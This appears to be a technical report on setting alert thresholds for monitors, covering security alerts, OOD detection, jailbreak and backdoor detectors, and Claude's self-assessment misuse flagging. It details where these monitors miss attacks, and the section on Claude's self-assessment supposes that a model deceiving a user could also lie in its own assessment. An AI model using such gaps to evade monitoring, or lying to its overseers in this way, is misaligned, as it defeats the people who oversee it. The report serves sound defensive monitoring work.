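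Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recommend this approach for security teams because thresholds set by hand usually produce too many alerts or too few. They ranked alerts by a combination of features, such as how rare an alert was and how many different detection rules had fired on the same machine. Across eight datasets, this ranking averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the severity level each rule's author had assigned. They assumed that every alert takes the same time to review, and admit this may be an oversimplification.

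A small review team can miss much of the harmful content even when the inputs are ranked well. *HateDay* (2024), a study of tweets posted on a single day, found that reviewing the 1% of tweets ranked most likely to be hateful would catch only 20–40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that precision was low even among the highest-scoring tweets. On average, 38% of the top 0.5% were merely offensive, meaning they used profane or aggressive language but didn't attack a protected group.

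The two rules are connected by a queue, because each new case delays the ones behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled a system in which a language model can pass uncertain answers to human experts. Under the best policy, a case goes to review when the expected cost of an error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the extra congestion. If congestion adds $10 to each $5 review in the chatbot example, the cutoff rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and reviewers should skip messages scoring between 7 and 8. In one test on medical exam questions, where experts could handle about one case for every five that arrived, learning algorithms that ignored the queue had more than 200 times the avoidable cost of the best algorithm that accounted for it.

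### When a harmless new use becomes common

Suppose a popular app starts sending the chatbot 5,000 harmless messages a day in an unfamiliar format, and they all score between 8 and 9. The number of harmful messages stays the same.

| Rule | Messages read per day | Harmful messages found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost rule, threshold left at 7 | 7,000 | 55 |
| Cost rule, probabilities updated for each score band | 1,600 | 35 |
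| Capacity rule, 500 reviews | 500 | about 21 |
| Cost rule, new format treated as a separate group | 2,000 | 55 |

If the team keeps its old threshold, the number of reviews more than triples, which is easy to notice. Under the capacity rule, the workload doesn't change, but the new messages fill most of the queue and the team finds about half as many harmful messages. The length of the queue won't show this, though the share of justified alerts falls from 8% to about 4%.

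Updating the probabilities creates a different problem, because the band from 8 to 9 now contains 20 harmful messages out of 5,400, or 0.37%, which is below the cutoff. Under the cost rule, reviewers would skip this band but continue to read messages scoring between 7 and 8, and no single threshold can produce that result.

Treating the new format as its own group restores the original result, but the team needs evidence that the group is safe. If reviewers read about 600 randomly chosen messages from it and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.5% of the group is harmful. With a cutoff of 0.05%, they would need to read about 6,000. The team also has to keep checking the group, since an attacker could copy the format.

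### A threshold that moves with each label

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) presents a method for image classifiers whose engineers have no examples of out-of-distribution (OOD) images before deployment. The method is meant to limit the share of OOD images the monitor misses while asking people to review as few images as possible.

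The paper counts ordinary images as the positives, so its "false positive" is an OOD image that the monitor lets through, and its "true-positive rate" is the share of ordinary images that pass without a flag. The usual setting of a 95% true-positive rate therefore flags 5% of ordinary images. With that setting, the paper reports false-positive rates of 60% to 96% on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, which means that monitors detected only 4% to 40% of the OOD images. The target of at most 5% false positives is a detection rate of at least 95%. The paper also gives unusual images low scores, so the steps below reverse its scale:

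1. The threshold starts at the lowest possible score, so reviewers label every input.
2. Later, they label every input that scores above the current threshold and a random share *p* of those below it. The experiments used *p* = 20%.
3. For each possible threshold, the algorithm uses the labelled OOD inputs to estimate what share of OOD inputs would score below it and be missed.
4. It adds a margin for uncertainty and chooses the highest threshold at which the total is no more than 5%.
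5. It repeats this for every new input.

The random sample in step 2 keeps the method from underestimating how many OOD inputs the monitor misses. Suppose 100 OOD inputs arrive, of which 90 score above the threshold and 10 below. If reviewers read only flagged inputs, they would find only those 90, and the monitor would appear to miss nothing. The algorithm would then raise the threshold, and could keep raising it as older labels dropped out of use.

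With a 20% sample, reviewers also find about two of the ten missed inputs. Each of these represents five, because it had a one-in-five chance of being read. The estimated miss rate is then 10 out of 90 + 10, or 10%. (This version of the calculation, which divides by the total weight, comes from the group's next paper.)

### How the margin shrinks

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for one check at a time chosen in advance. This algorithm checks after every input, so it has many more chances to be unlucky. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use a margin based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its true value over an unlimited number of observations. With *N* labelled OOD inputs, the margin in their experiments was

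0.5 · √( (*v*/*N*) · ( log log(0.75·*v*·*N*) + log(1/δ) ) )

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, which they set at 20%. The factor *v* is 1 when reviewers read everything and grows when more of the OOD labels come from the random sample. With *v* = 1, the formula gives these margins:

| Labelled OOD inputs | Margin, percentage points | Highest estimated miss rate allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
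| 100 | 8.8 | None, so reviewers read everything |
| 354 | 4.8 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 4.0% |

The threshold therefore starts too low and rises as evidence accumulates. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate stays within the limit at all times after a short initial period. The proof assumes that inputs are independent, labels are correct and the distribution of OOD inputs doesn't change.

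The guarantee also uses a larger margin than the experiments did. With 1,000 possible thresholds, the proven margin would not fall to 5 points until reviewers had labelled about 16,600 OOD inputs. The researchers considered this too pessimistic in practice, so they kept the form of the formula and chose smaller constants by simulating coin tosses. Their results support this version, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

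### What the experiments found

The researchers first tested the method on artificial scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for ordinary inputs and one for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The method kept the miss rate at or below 5%, while a version without the margin exceeded that limit. They obtained similar results using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the ordinary data and other image collections as the OOD data.

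The amount of review was considerable. The table shows how many artificial inputs reviewers had to label, on average, before the threshold could move at all:

| Share of inputs that were OOD | Inputs labelled first | OOD inputs among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, is nearly constant, so the wait depends on how quickly OOD inputs arrive. A team could use the same algorithm for harm by asking reviewers to label inputs as harmful or harmless. But in the service described earlier, with 100 harmful inputs in a million, reviewers would have to read about 3.5 million inputs before the threshold could move. At five minutes each, that would take almost 300,000 hours.

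Reviewers also still have much to read afterwards. With the artificial scores and 20% OOD inputs, the highest threshold that keeps misses at 5% flags 11% of ordinary inputs. Reviewers would read the 28% of all inputs that the monitor flags and another 14% for the random sample, or 42% in total. Reducing the sample from 20% to 1% of unflagged inputs would remove most of the extra reading, but by the formula for *v*, the team would then need about five times as many OOD labels for the same margin.

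### What happens when the inputs change

Halfway through some tests, the researchers replaced the OOD inputs with others that were harder to tell from ordinary ones. In the artificial data, keeping the threshold that had been best before the change would raise the miss rate from 5% to about 8%. Bringing it back to 5% would require flagging 16% of ordinary inputs instead of 11%.

An algorithm that uses every past label reacts slowly because old OOD inputs dominate its estimate. The researchers tried using only the latest 5,000 or 10,000 OOD labels. The smaller window adapted faster, but its margin cannot fall below about 1.4 points, so the monitor continues to flag more ordinary inputs than necessary. When one input in five is OOD, replacing even 5,000 labels takes about 25,000 inputs, and the miss rate exceeded 5% during that time.

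The algorithm can also report a change when the estimated miss rate minus the margin exceeds 5%. In one version, it then deletes its labels and starts again, with reviewers reading everything. Restarting stops the misses immediately but flags every ordinary input until enough new labels arrive. It doesn't prevent misses that occur before the algorithm detects the change.

The method doesn't correct for a harmless change, because it calculates the miss rate from OOD labels alone. If ordinary scores move closer to the OOD ones, the share of OOD inputs missed stays the same, so the limit still holds. But in the paper's test of this kind of change, the best threshold would flag about 20% of ordinary inputs instead of 16%. If reviewers marked the 5,000 new chatbot messages as harmless every day for a year, those labels would never raise the threshold.

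*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extended the method by retraining the score on the OOD inputs that reviewers find. Starting from an energy score, this improved the share of ordinary images that passed without a flag by over 40% in some tests. Because the new score had specialised in the old OOD images, the miss rate after a shift at first exceeded the limit by more than with a fixed score, but it soon recovered. ASAT still represents ordinary inputs with a fixed collection from before deployment, so it doesn't learn from harmless labels either. A team that wants fewer alerts about a harmless new use has to add those inputs to the reference data or give them their own threshold.

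### Mistaken, tired and late reviewers

Both papers assume that reviewers are always right, which Yamada and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose reviewers of the artificial data wrongly label 1% of ordinary inputs as OOD. Most of these inputs score below the threshold, so they are counted as misses and add about 3.4 percentage points to the estimated miss rate, which is allowed to reach only 5%. The algorithm would then lower the threshold and flag more ordinary inputs. If only one input in 10,000 were harmful, the same 1% error rate would produce about 100 false labels for every true one.

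Reviewers also miss real cases, especially when those cases are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026) call this the prevalence effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In a field experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform, 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts, which are immature blood cells. The researchers varied how often blasts appeared among the practice cases for which participants learned the correct answer. Participants missed fewer blasts when the practice cases were evenly split between images with and without them. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. A security team could mix known attacks into its queue in a similar way, but real attacks are usually far rarer than 20%, so the benefit may differ.

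Alert fatigue makes such mistakes more likely. Uetz and colleagues use the term for analysts so overwhelmed by false alerts that they tend to miss real attacks. In one company they studied, a single monitoring tool with six active rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to reduce the load by filtering, ranking and grouping alerts or by adding context to them.

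Lowering the threshold can tire reviewers so much that they find fewer harmful messages. In the chatbot example, suppose reviewers recognise 90% of harmful messages when they read 500 messages a day, but only 60% when they read 2,000. They would find 36 harmful messages with the higher threshold and 33 with the lower one. These percentages are invented, but a team can measure its own by planting known cases. The simple cost rule leaves out this effect because it treats each review as independent of the others.

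Labels also arrive late. Vishwakarma and colleagues' algorithm receives each label immediately, but in Saketos and colleagues' model a label arrives only after the case has passed through the queue, so a burst of alerts delays the labels that would show whether the threshold is wrong.

Saketos and colleagues also showed how much damage selective review can do. One of their algorithms relied on the average of the labels it had collected. If the first few answers at some confidence level happened to be correct, it stopped sending answers at that level to experts, so it received no more labels that could correct its estimate. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, its avoidable loss ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs with fewer reviews generally did worse. Their main algorithm avoids this by treating the language model as unreliable at each level until enough labels show otherwise.

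That caution works in a model where reliability never changes, but in a real system, an input type that was safe last month may not be safe now. A team therefore still needs to review some random inputs below the threshold. One way to limit the extra reviewing is Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, which sends a post to a separate, high-priority queue when its label would be especially informative and allows only one such post to wait at a time.

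## Jailbreak detectors on real chatbot traffic

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot answer a request it was trained to refuse. An operator screening for jailbreaks needs an alert threshold before the chatbot has any users, so researchers commonly set one using a public collection of harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that, for most of the detectors they tested, a threshold set this way did not keep false alarms at the intended level on prompts from real users.

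### What the detectors measure

Four of the five detectors use signals from inside the language model while it processes a prompt. HiddenDetect compares the model's internal activations with a direction associated with refusing requests. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which show how training on the prompt would change the model's parameters, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. The linear probe, a small classifier like the Gemini probes, was trained on the activations from 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The only detector that doesn't use internal signals measures perplexity, or how improbable a prompt's wording is.

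The remaining detector, MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics), comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. It is a relative of the nearest-neighbour scores used on logs and images. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and MTK stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts at each one. When a new prompt arrives, MTK sorts all 1,600 by their distance from it, layer by layer, and averages the ranks of the *k* nearest benign ones:

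average rank = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) · Σ m_j

Here m_j is the number of malicious reference prompts that are closer than the *j*-th benign one, and *k* is normally 10. The average rank is 5.5 if all ten benign prompts are closer than every malicious one, and 8.5 if three malicious prompts are closer than all ten. An isolation forest trained on benign prompts then scores the whole list of ranks, one per layer. The score therefore measures how far a prompt departs from the benign pattern, which is not quite the same as how malicious it is.

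Zhang and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions from the company Databricks. They reported that MTK caught 95% of one kind of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues roughly reproduced this result, detecting 93% of attacks with a false-alarm rate close to 5% on other Dolly prompts.

They then took thresholds set on 200 Dolly prompts and applied them to 500 benign prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. They ran every detector on four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and measured detection on twelve kinds of published attack.

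### False alarms on real users' prompts

The table shows the share of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged. Every figure should have been about 5%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
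| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The thresholds also exceeded the target on WildChat in 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations. HiddenDetect on Mistral was the exception both times. It flagged very little and caught only 4% of attacks.

Some of the excess could be bad luck in a calibration set of only 200 prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues put the upper limit of what chance would normally produce at about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a cruder limit that holds however the scores are distributed. If *q* is the intended rate and *m* the number of independent calibration prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is no more than

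*q* + √( log(2/δ) / (2*m*) )

For 200 prompts, a 5% target and δ = 5%, the limit is 14.6%. Half the rates in the table exceed even that, probably because future prompts do not resemble the calibration prompts, which both this limit and the conformal guarantee assume they do.

Other detectors have shown similar gaps. *SALLIE* (2026), which also reads a model's internal states, required one version to flag at most 0.1% of benign validation prompts, but that version flagged 6% of the benign text in the test set.

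### Why the threshold was too low

Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold that only a few Dolly prompts exceed is too low for real traffic. On Llama-2, one in 20 Dolly prompts scored above MTK's threshold, compared with almost one in four ToxicChat prompts.

One reason is that the calibration data was too similar to the detectors' benign reference prompts. Of MTK's 800 benign reference prompts, 300 come from Dolly, and the linear probe was trained on the same 800. Tehabsim and colleagues removed any prompt that appeared in both the reference and calibration data, but the two sets still shared a source and presumably a style.

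Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector has no reference prompts and its false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was still 12% to 17%. Real users probably write about more subjects, and less tidily, than people who compile instruction collections.

Tehabsim and colleagues checked two other explanations. To test whether the small calibration set was the cause, they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and the false-alarm rate stayed below the rate with the Dolly threshold. They also removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak, in case some of the "benign" prompts were really attacks, and the rates hardly changed. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts worked better on the other than Dolly thresholds did, although not perfectly.

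Curated prompts sometimes score high. In the *SALLIE* tests, most of the false alarms just described came from two curated collections, including Dolly. An operator can't correct a threshold set on curated prompts by adding a standard margin, because the error depends on the detector and may go in either direction.

### What recalibration cost

The obvious fix is to set the threshold on real prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on about 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts and measured the result on a separate 500. The table shows the results for MTK, with detection rates averaged over the twelve kinds of attack.

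| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | False alarms, recalibrated to 5% | Detection, recalibrated to 5% | Detection, recalibrated to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

Recalibration fixed the false alarms but lowered detection rates. With the Dolly threshold, MTK had detected 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 and 93.3% on Llama-3, but much of that performance came from a threshold that flagged far more benign prompts than intended. The linear probe's detection rate fell by a similar amount, from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

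An operator could keep the lower threshold and accept the extra alerts. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 are attacks, MTK's Dolly threshold on Llama-2 would flag about 182,000 more benign prompts a day than the recalibrated threshold and catch about 40 more attacks. That is roughly 4,600 extra reviews for each additional attack caught. At $5 a review, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing an attack costs more than $23,000.

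A 5% false-alarm rate means about 50,000 false alarms a day in such a service, so Tehabsim and colleagues regard 1% as the more realistic setting. At 1%, the highest average detection rate for any detector that reads internal signals was 41.6%, achieved by the linear probe on Llama-3. A stricter threshold also doesn't necessarily make each alert more likely to be correct. On Llama-2, moving from 5% to 1% cut MTK's false alarms to about a quarter and its detections to slightly less than a quarter, so the share of alerts that were correct didn't improve. The 1% results are rough because they depend on about five flagged prompts out of 500.

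Recalibration can reduce detection even more than this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. In two of the tests, one detector scored ordinary documents so high that holding false alarms to 1% required a threshold at the top of the scale. At that threshold, the detector missed more than 98% of the attacks.

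### High AUROC with low detection

MTK can detect as few as an eighth of attacks despite an average AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96 on the four models, because AUROC is the average detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. False-alarm rates below 5% have only a twentieth of the weight in that average, and rates below 1% only a hundredth. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC while performing badly at the low false-alarm rates an operator would use.

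The lowest detection rate that a given AUROC allows follows from this. At false-alarm rate *f*, the worst case is a detector that catches every attack as soon as the rate rises above *f*, which gives

detection rate ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/*f*

| AUROC | Guaranteed detection at 5% false alarms | Guaranteed detection at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0% |
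| 0.995 | 90% | 50% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can therefore miss every attack at a 1% false-alarm rate. Most detectors do better than this worst case, but some of Tehabsim and colleagues' results came close to it. For one kind of attack on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942, so on average 5.8% of benign prompts outscored an attack. The threshold flagged 5.4% of benign prompts and caught only 11.4% of these attacks, because most of the attack scores were bunched just below it. A threshold that flagged 7.6% of benign prompts would have caught them all. If the benign and attack scores had followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, MTK would have caught about 73% of the attacks while flagging 5.4% of benign prompts.

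A slightly different calibration sample could have moved that threshold enough to completely change the result. Other failures were more stable. On Llama-3, MTK caught only 0.2% of the same kind of attack, despite an AUROC of 0.918. HiddenDetect's AUROC for that attack on the same model was 0.09, which means its ranking was reversed, as with some log and image detectors. An operator therefore needs to know both the AUROC and the detection rate. If the AUROC is low, the detector needs a different score. When the AUROC is high but few attacks are caught, a better threshold may help, provided the reviewers can handle more alerts.

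The lower limit also helps check published figures. *RankShift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.983 for a detector on one set of server logs, but only 21.3% detection at a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. *RankShift* correctly explains that the two numbers measure different properties, but if both described the same scores on the same data, detection would have to be at least 63%. The two results presumably come from different samples or scores.

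Averages over many kinds of attack can hide the kinds that a detector mostly misses. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, Tehabsim and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model caught less than 20% of at least one kind of attack, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that kind. They counted only kinds with at least 50 test prompts. They recommend reporting detection separately for each kind of attack, at a stated false-alarm rate measured on realistic traffic.

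### The effect of the reference prompts

The reference prompts also affect detection, because they determine the scores. Zhang and colleagues built MTK's reference data from different combinations of three benign and three malicious collections. The AUROC averaged 0.88, and they concluded that performance was consistently strong. But they reported only AUROC for this test, and AUROC can stay about the same while detection at a particular threshold changes a lot.

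Tehabsim and colleagues repeated MTK's evaluation with about 50 random seeds, which control the choice of reference prompts among other things. The average AUROC varied relatively little, but in every run MTK caught less than 20% of at least one kind of attack. When they redrew only the reference prompts and held everything else fixed, the detection rate for one kind of attack on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

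The seeds in MTK's published settings gave the best average AUROC of the 50 runs on three models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why those seeds were chosen, but an operator who samples a new reference set should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

To test whether particular reference prompts cause such differences, they replaced 200 of the 800 malicious ones with prompts resembling one kind of attack, then reset the threshold to give 5% false alarms. In a control test, they used ordinary malicious prompts as the replacements. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the targeted replacement raised detection of that kind of attack from about 1% or less to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven kinds by six to seven percentage points. The control changed almost nothing. On Mistral, the targeted replacement instead lowered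 detection of the targeted kind and cut the average for the others from 47% to under 10%.

An operator who adds examples of the latest attack to the reference data could weaken the monitor against older attacks. The operator needs to check both the threshold and the detection rate for each kind of attack after every such change, because new reference prompts also change the scores of benign prompts.

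Small errors in the reference data can also affect a detector's measured performance. Three of the malicious reference prompts for Llama-2 contained formatting artifacts left over from the source collection. Across the 50 runs, MTK's AUROC for one kind of attack was higher when the reference data contained more of these artifacts. Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered that AUROC. Part of the detector's measured ability to rank those attacks therefore came from the artifacts, although they contributed little to its low detection rate at the 5% threshold.

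Adding harmless examples to a detector's training data can also make it miss more attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested benign prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on Dolly, seven other detectors flagged between 3% and 55% of these prompts. MTK flagged only 2%, but a quarter of its benign reference prompts came from the same collection. When the researchers added similar harmless prompts to the training data of the other seven detectors, all seven raised fewer false alarms on such prompts, but six also caught fewer attacks. In the worst case, false alarms on these prompts fell from 3% to 1% while detection dropped from 73% to 41%, which would leave most operators worse off.

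### How far the results apply

ToxicChat and WildChat represent real traffic better than Dolly does, but they don't cover every kind of chatbot. A banking assistant or a coding tool would receive different prompts and need its own calibration data. WildChat's labels are also automatic, so some of the prompts counted as false alarms may have been flagged correctly.

The attackers in these tests used published prompts and did not adapt them to the detector, so detection could be worse against someone who did. The averages give every kind of attack equal weight, although one had only 19 test prompts and several had 500. The detection rates count all attack prompts, whether or not they would have worked, so a missed prompt does not necessarily lead to harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that an automatic grader had called harmful, only three contained help that someone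 could act on.

The comparison does not fairly rank the detectors, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect for the tests, as well as GradSafe on three of the four models. The released MTK code lacked the step that sets the threshold, so they also had to approximate that part of the original evaluation. All four models are small and old by current standards. Larger systems might do better, but the problem is not confined to small ones. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes monitor Google's Gemini, also concluded that shifts in the distribution of inputs remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

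### When users switch to a different task

A threshold can also fail when users bring a new kind of work to the chatbot. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SpecGuard* with a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and activated by a secret trigger. Their detector tracks the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up chatbots. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, or pieces of text, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. A low acceptance rate is suspicious because, when a backdoor activates, the large model usually departs from what the clean draft model predicts and accepts fewer proposals.

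The normal acceptance rate depends on the task. On clean prompts it averaged about 0.83 for math problems, where the next token is often easy to predict, and about 0.68 for summaries, which can be worded in many ways. A threshold of 0.70 might suit a service that handles only math, but it would flag a large share of harmless summaries.

The acceptance rate still separated triggered prompts from clean ones within each task, with an AUROC of 1.00 for mathematics, 0.98 for general chat, 0.97 for computer code and 0.87 for summaries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the right threshold changes with the task but the acceptance rate remains a useful signal, though summaries are harder. They recommend calibrating on recent traffic from the service itself and don't think each task needs a new detector.

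Wen and colleagues also pooled clean prompts from all four tasks and scored them on one scale, which gave an AUROC of 0.97. Even so, most of the false alarms from a single threshold could still fall on summaries. An operator who can tell which task a prompt belongs to could set a separate threshold for each task, as with the languages in the earlier conformal example. Wen and colleagues don't report how many false alarms a threshold set on one task would cause on another.

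Replacing the language model can have the same effect even if the prompts don't change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that after ordinary model updates, a probe threshold set for 1% false alarms flagged up to 15% of benign prompts, while the AUROC changed by less than 0.006. Rescoring stored benign prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold brought the false alarm rate back to about 1%, with no new labels.

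## Claude and Discord: what happens after an input is flagged

The damage from a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a monitor that silently marks conversations for later review. That year the messaging platform Discord admitted that a bug had turned its image monitor's flags into account bans.

### A monitor that judges content

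According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's system adds a short hidden instruction after each reply for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, then explains its assessment in one sentence. Anthropic has used this self-assessment since June 2026. Users don't see the results. A flag does not block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*; separate safeguards handle blocking in real time.

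Claude can assess a conversation with little extra computation because it has just processed the text and the intermediate results are still in memory, whereas a separate safety model would have to reread the whole conversation. *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that the assessment adds less than 2% to the computation required, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard. Because the increase is so small, Anthropic doesn't need a cruder detector to choose which conversations deserve a closer look.

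Self-assessment scores a conversation by what it is about, so rarity doesn't directly affect the score. The Welsh schools in the conformal example would not cause a flood of alerts, provided Claude understands Welsh. Harmful conversations also keep their high scores when they become common. Prothom Alo reports that in August the system linked more than 100,000 cases involving child sexual abuse to a single customer. A frequency-based detector might eventually have given these cases low scores, as with the website scrapers.

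This monitor has trouble with harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, such as those in which a security firm attacks a client's network with permission. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Anthropic's remedy for some of these cases. An administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction saying, for example, that a customer is authorised to look for weaknesses in a particular open-source program. Claude then stops flagging work on that program but still flags attacks on anything else. This has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for a group, but doesn't require calibration data.

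### Harms that the training left out

Claude can flag only what it recognises as harmful, so its self-assessment could miss a new kind of fraud that reads like routine bookkeeping. A rarity detector might flag the same fraud simply because it is unfamiliar.

Anthropic tested a milder version of this problem by removing all examples of cyber-attacks or financial fraud from the data that taught Claude to write assessments. 凤凰网 reports that the detection rate for the missing type barely fell, staying between 80% and just over 90% for fraud. Prothom Alo gives 90% for both types. Either result is much better than expected from a classifier that had learned a fixed list of categories.

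But fraud was new only to this stage of training. Claude had presumably read a great deal about it before, so the test shows that the company doesn't need assessment examples for every known type of harm, but not how the system would handle a harm that nobody has described.

The training method also passes on mistakes. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. A second stage rewarded Claude partly for giving priorities close to the stronger model's. Claude is therefore likely to overlook whatever the stronger model overlooks. A model that deceived the user in its reply could also lie in the assessment.

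Anthropic's Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. That is a good reason to use it, but nobody can count the harms that every method missed. A company worried about those harms could run a rarity detector alongside self-assessment and have people read a small, fixed number of the strangest conversations each day.

### Seven correct flags in a hundred

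On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it had marked as high priority. The false-alarm rate was 1%. These are the company's own figures, and the classifier is itself another language model following written instructions. The 78% does not account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

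If the stronger classifier used for comparison raises false alarms, the share of its flags that self-assessment matches could be a poor measure of how many harmful conversations self-assessment catches. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags all of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. About half of the roughly 2,000 conversations it flags are then harmless. Self-assessment could match 78% of those flags while catching anywhere from 56% to 100% of the harmful conversations.

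If the published rates are accurate, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 7% of the flags would be correct. Reading all 10,770 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 900 hours.

How well self-assessment works also depends on the model. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate and the largest caught 96%. A company that uses a small model for customers on cheaper plans can't assume that self-assessment will work as well for them.

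### Priorities and accounts

Reviewers can read the highest-priority conversations first. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are serious, and self-assessment flags 94 of them and marks each as high priority, along with 5% of the false alarms. The urgent queue then holds about 594 conversations, which take about 50 hours to read, and 16% of them are serious. The 5% figure is invented, and the benefit depends heavily on it. If half the false alarms were marked high priority, fewer than 2% of the conversations in the urgent queue would be serious.

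Anthropic also groups its flags by organisation every night, according to 凤凰网, and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team. Grouping turns the 100,000 cases from one customer into a single investigation, whereas reading them separately would take more than 8,000 hours.

Grouping flags by account works because chance errors rarely fall repeatedly on the same account. If 20,000 harmless accounts each have 50 conversations a day, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false flags a day. But if the errors are independent, only about three of those accounts will have five or more. At a detection rate of 78%, an account with ten harmful conversations among its 50 will reach five flags about 99% of the time.

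Real errors, however, cluster in particular accounts. If the monitor flags 20% of a security firm's legitimate work, the firm will reach five flags on about 98% of days. Harmless new uses also tend to cluster, because a new use usually comes from particular customers. Grouping flags by account removes most of the scattered errors but leaves the systematic ones. A reviewer can then clear a whole account at once and record the reason.

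The number of flags required must also grow with the account's traffic. An account with 5,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 50 false flags, so it would need a threshold of nearly 80 to keep its chance of a false alarm as low as that of the smaller accounts. A single conversation about a very serious harm should still be enough to trigger a review.

In November 2026 Anthropic began offering some business customers a related system, which Abdullahi describes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The system combines signs of misuse from many requests into one case, because attackers can split an operation into steps that each look harmless. The customer's own security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back. The team is more likely than Anthropic to know whether a suspicious test was authorised.

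### Comparing a whole window of traffic

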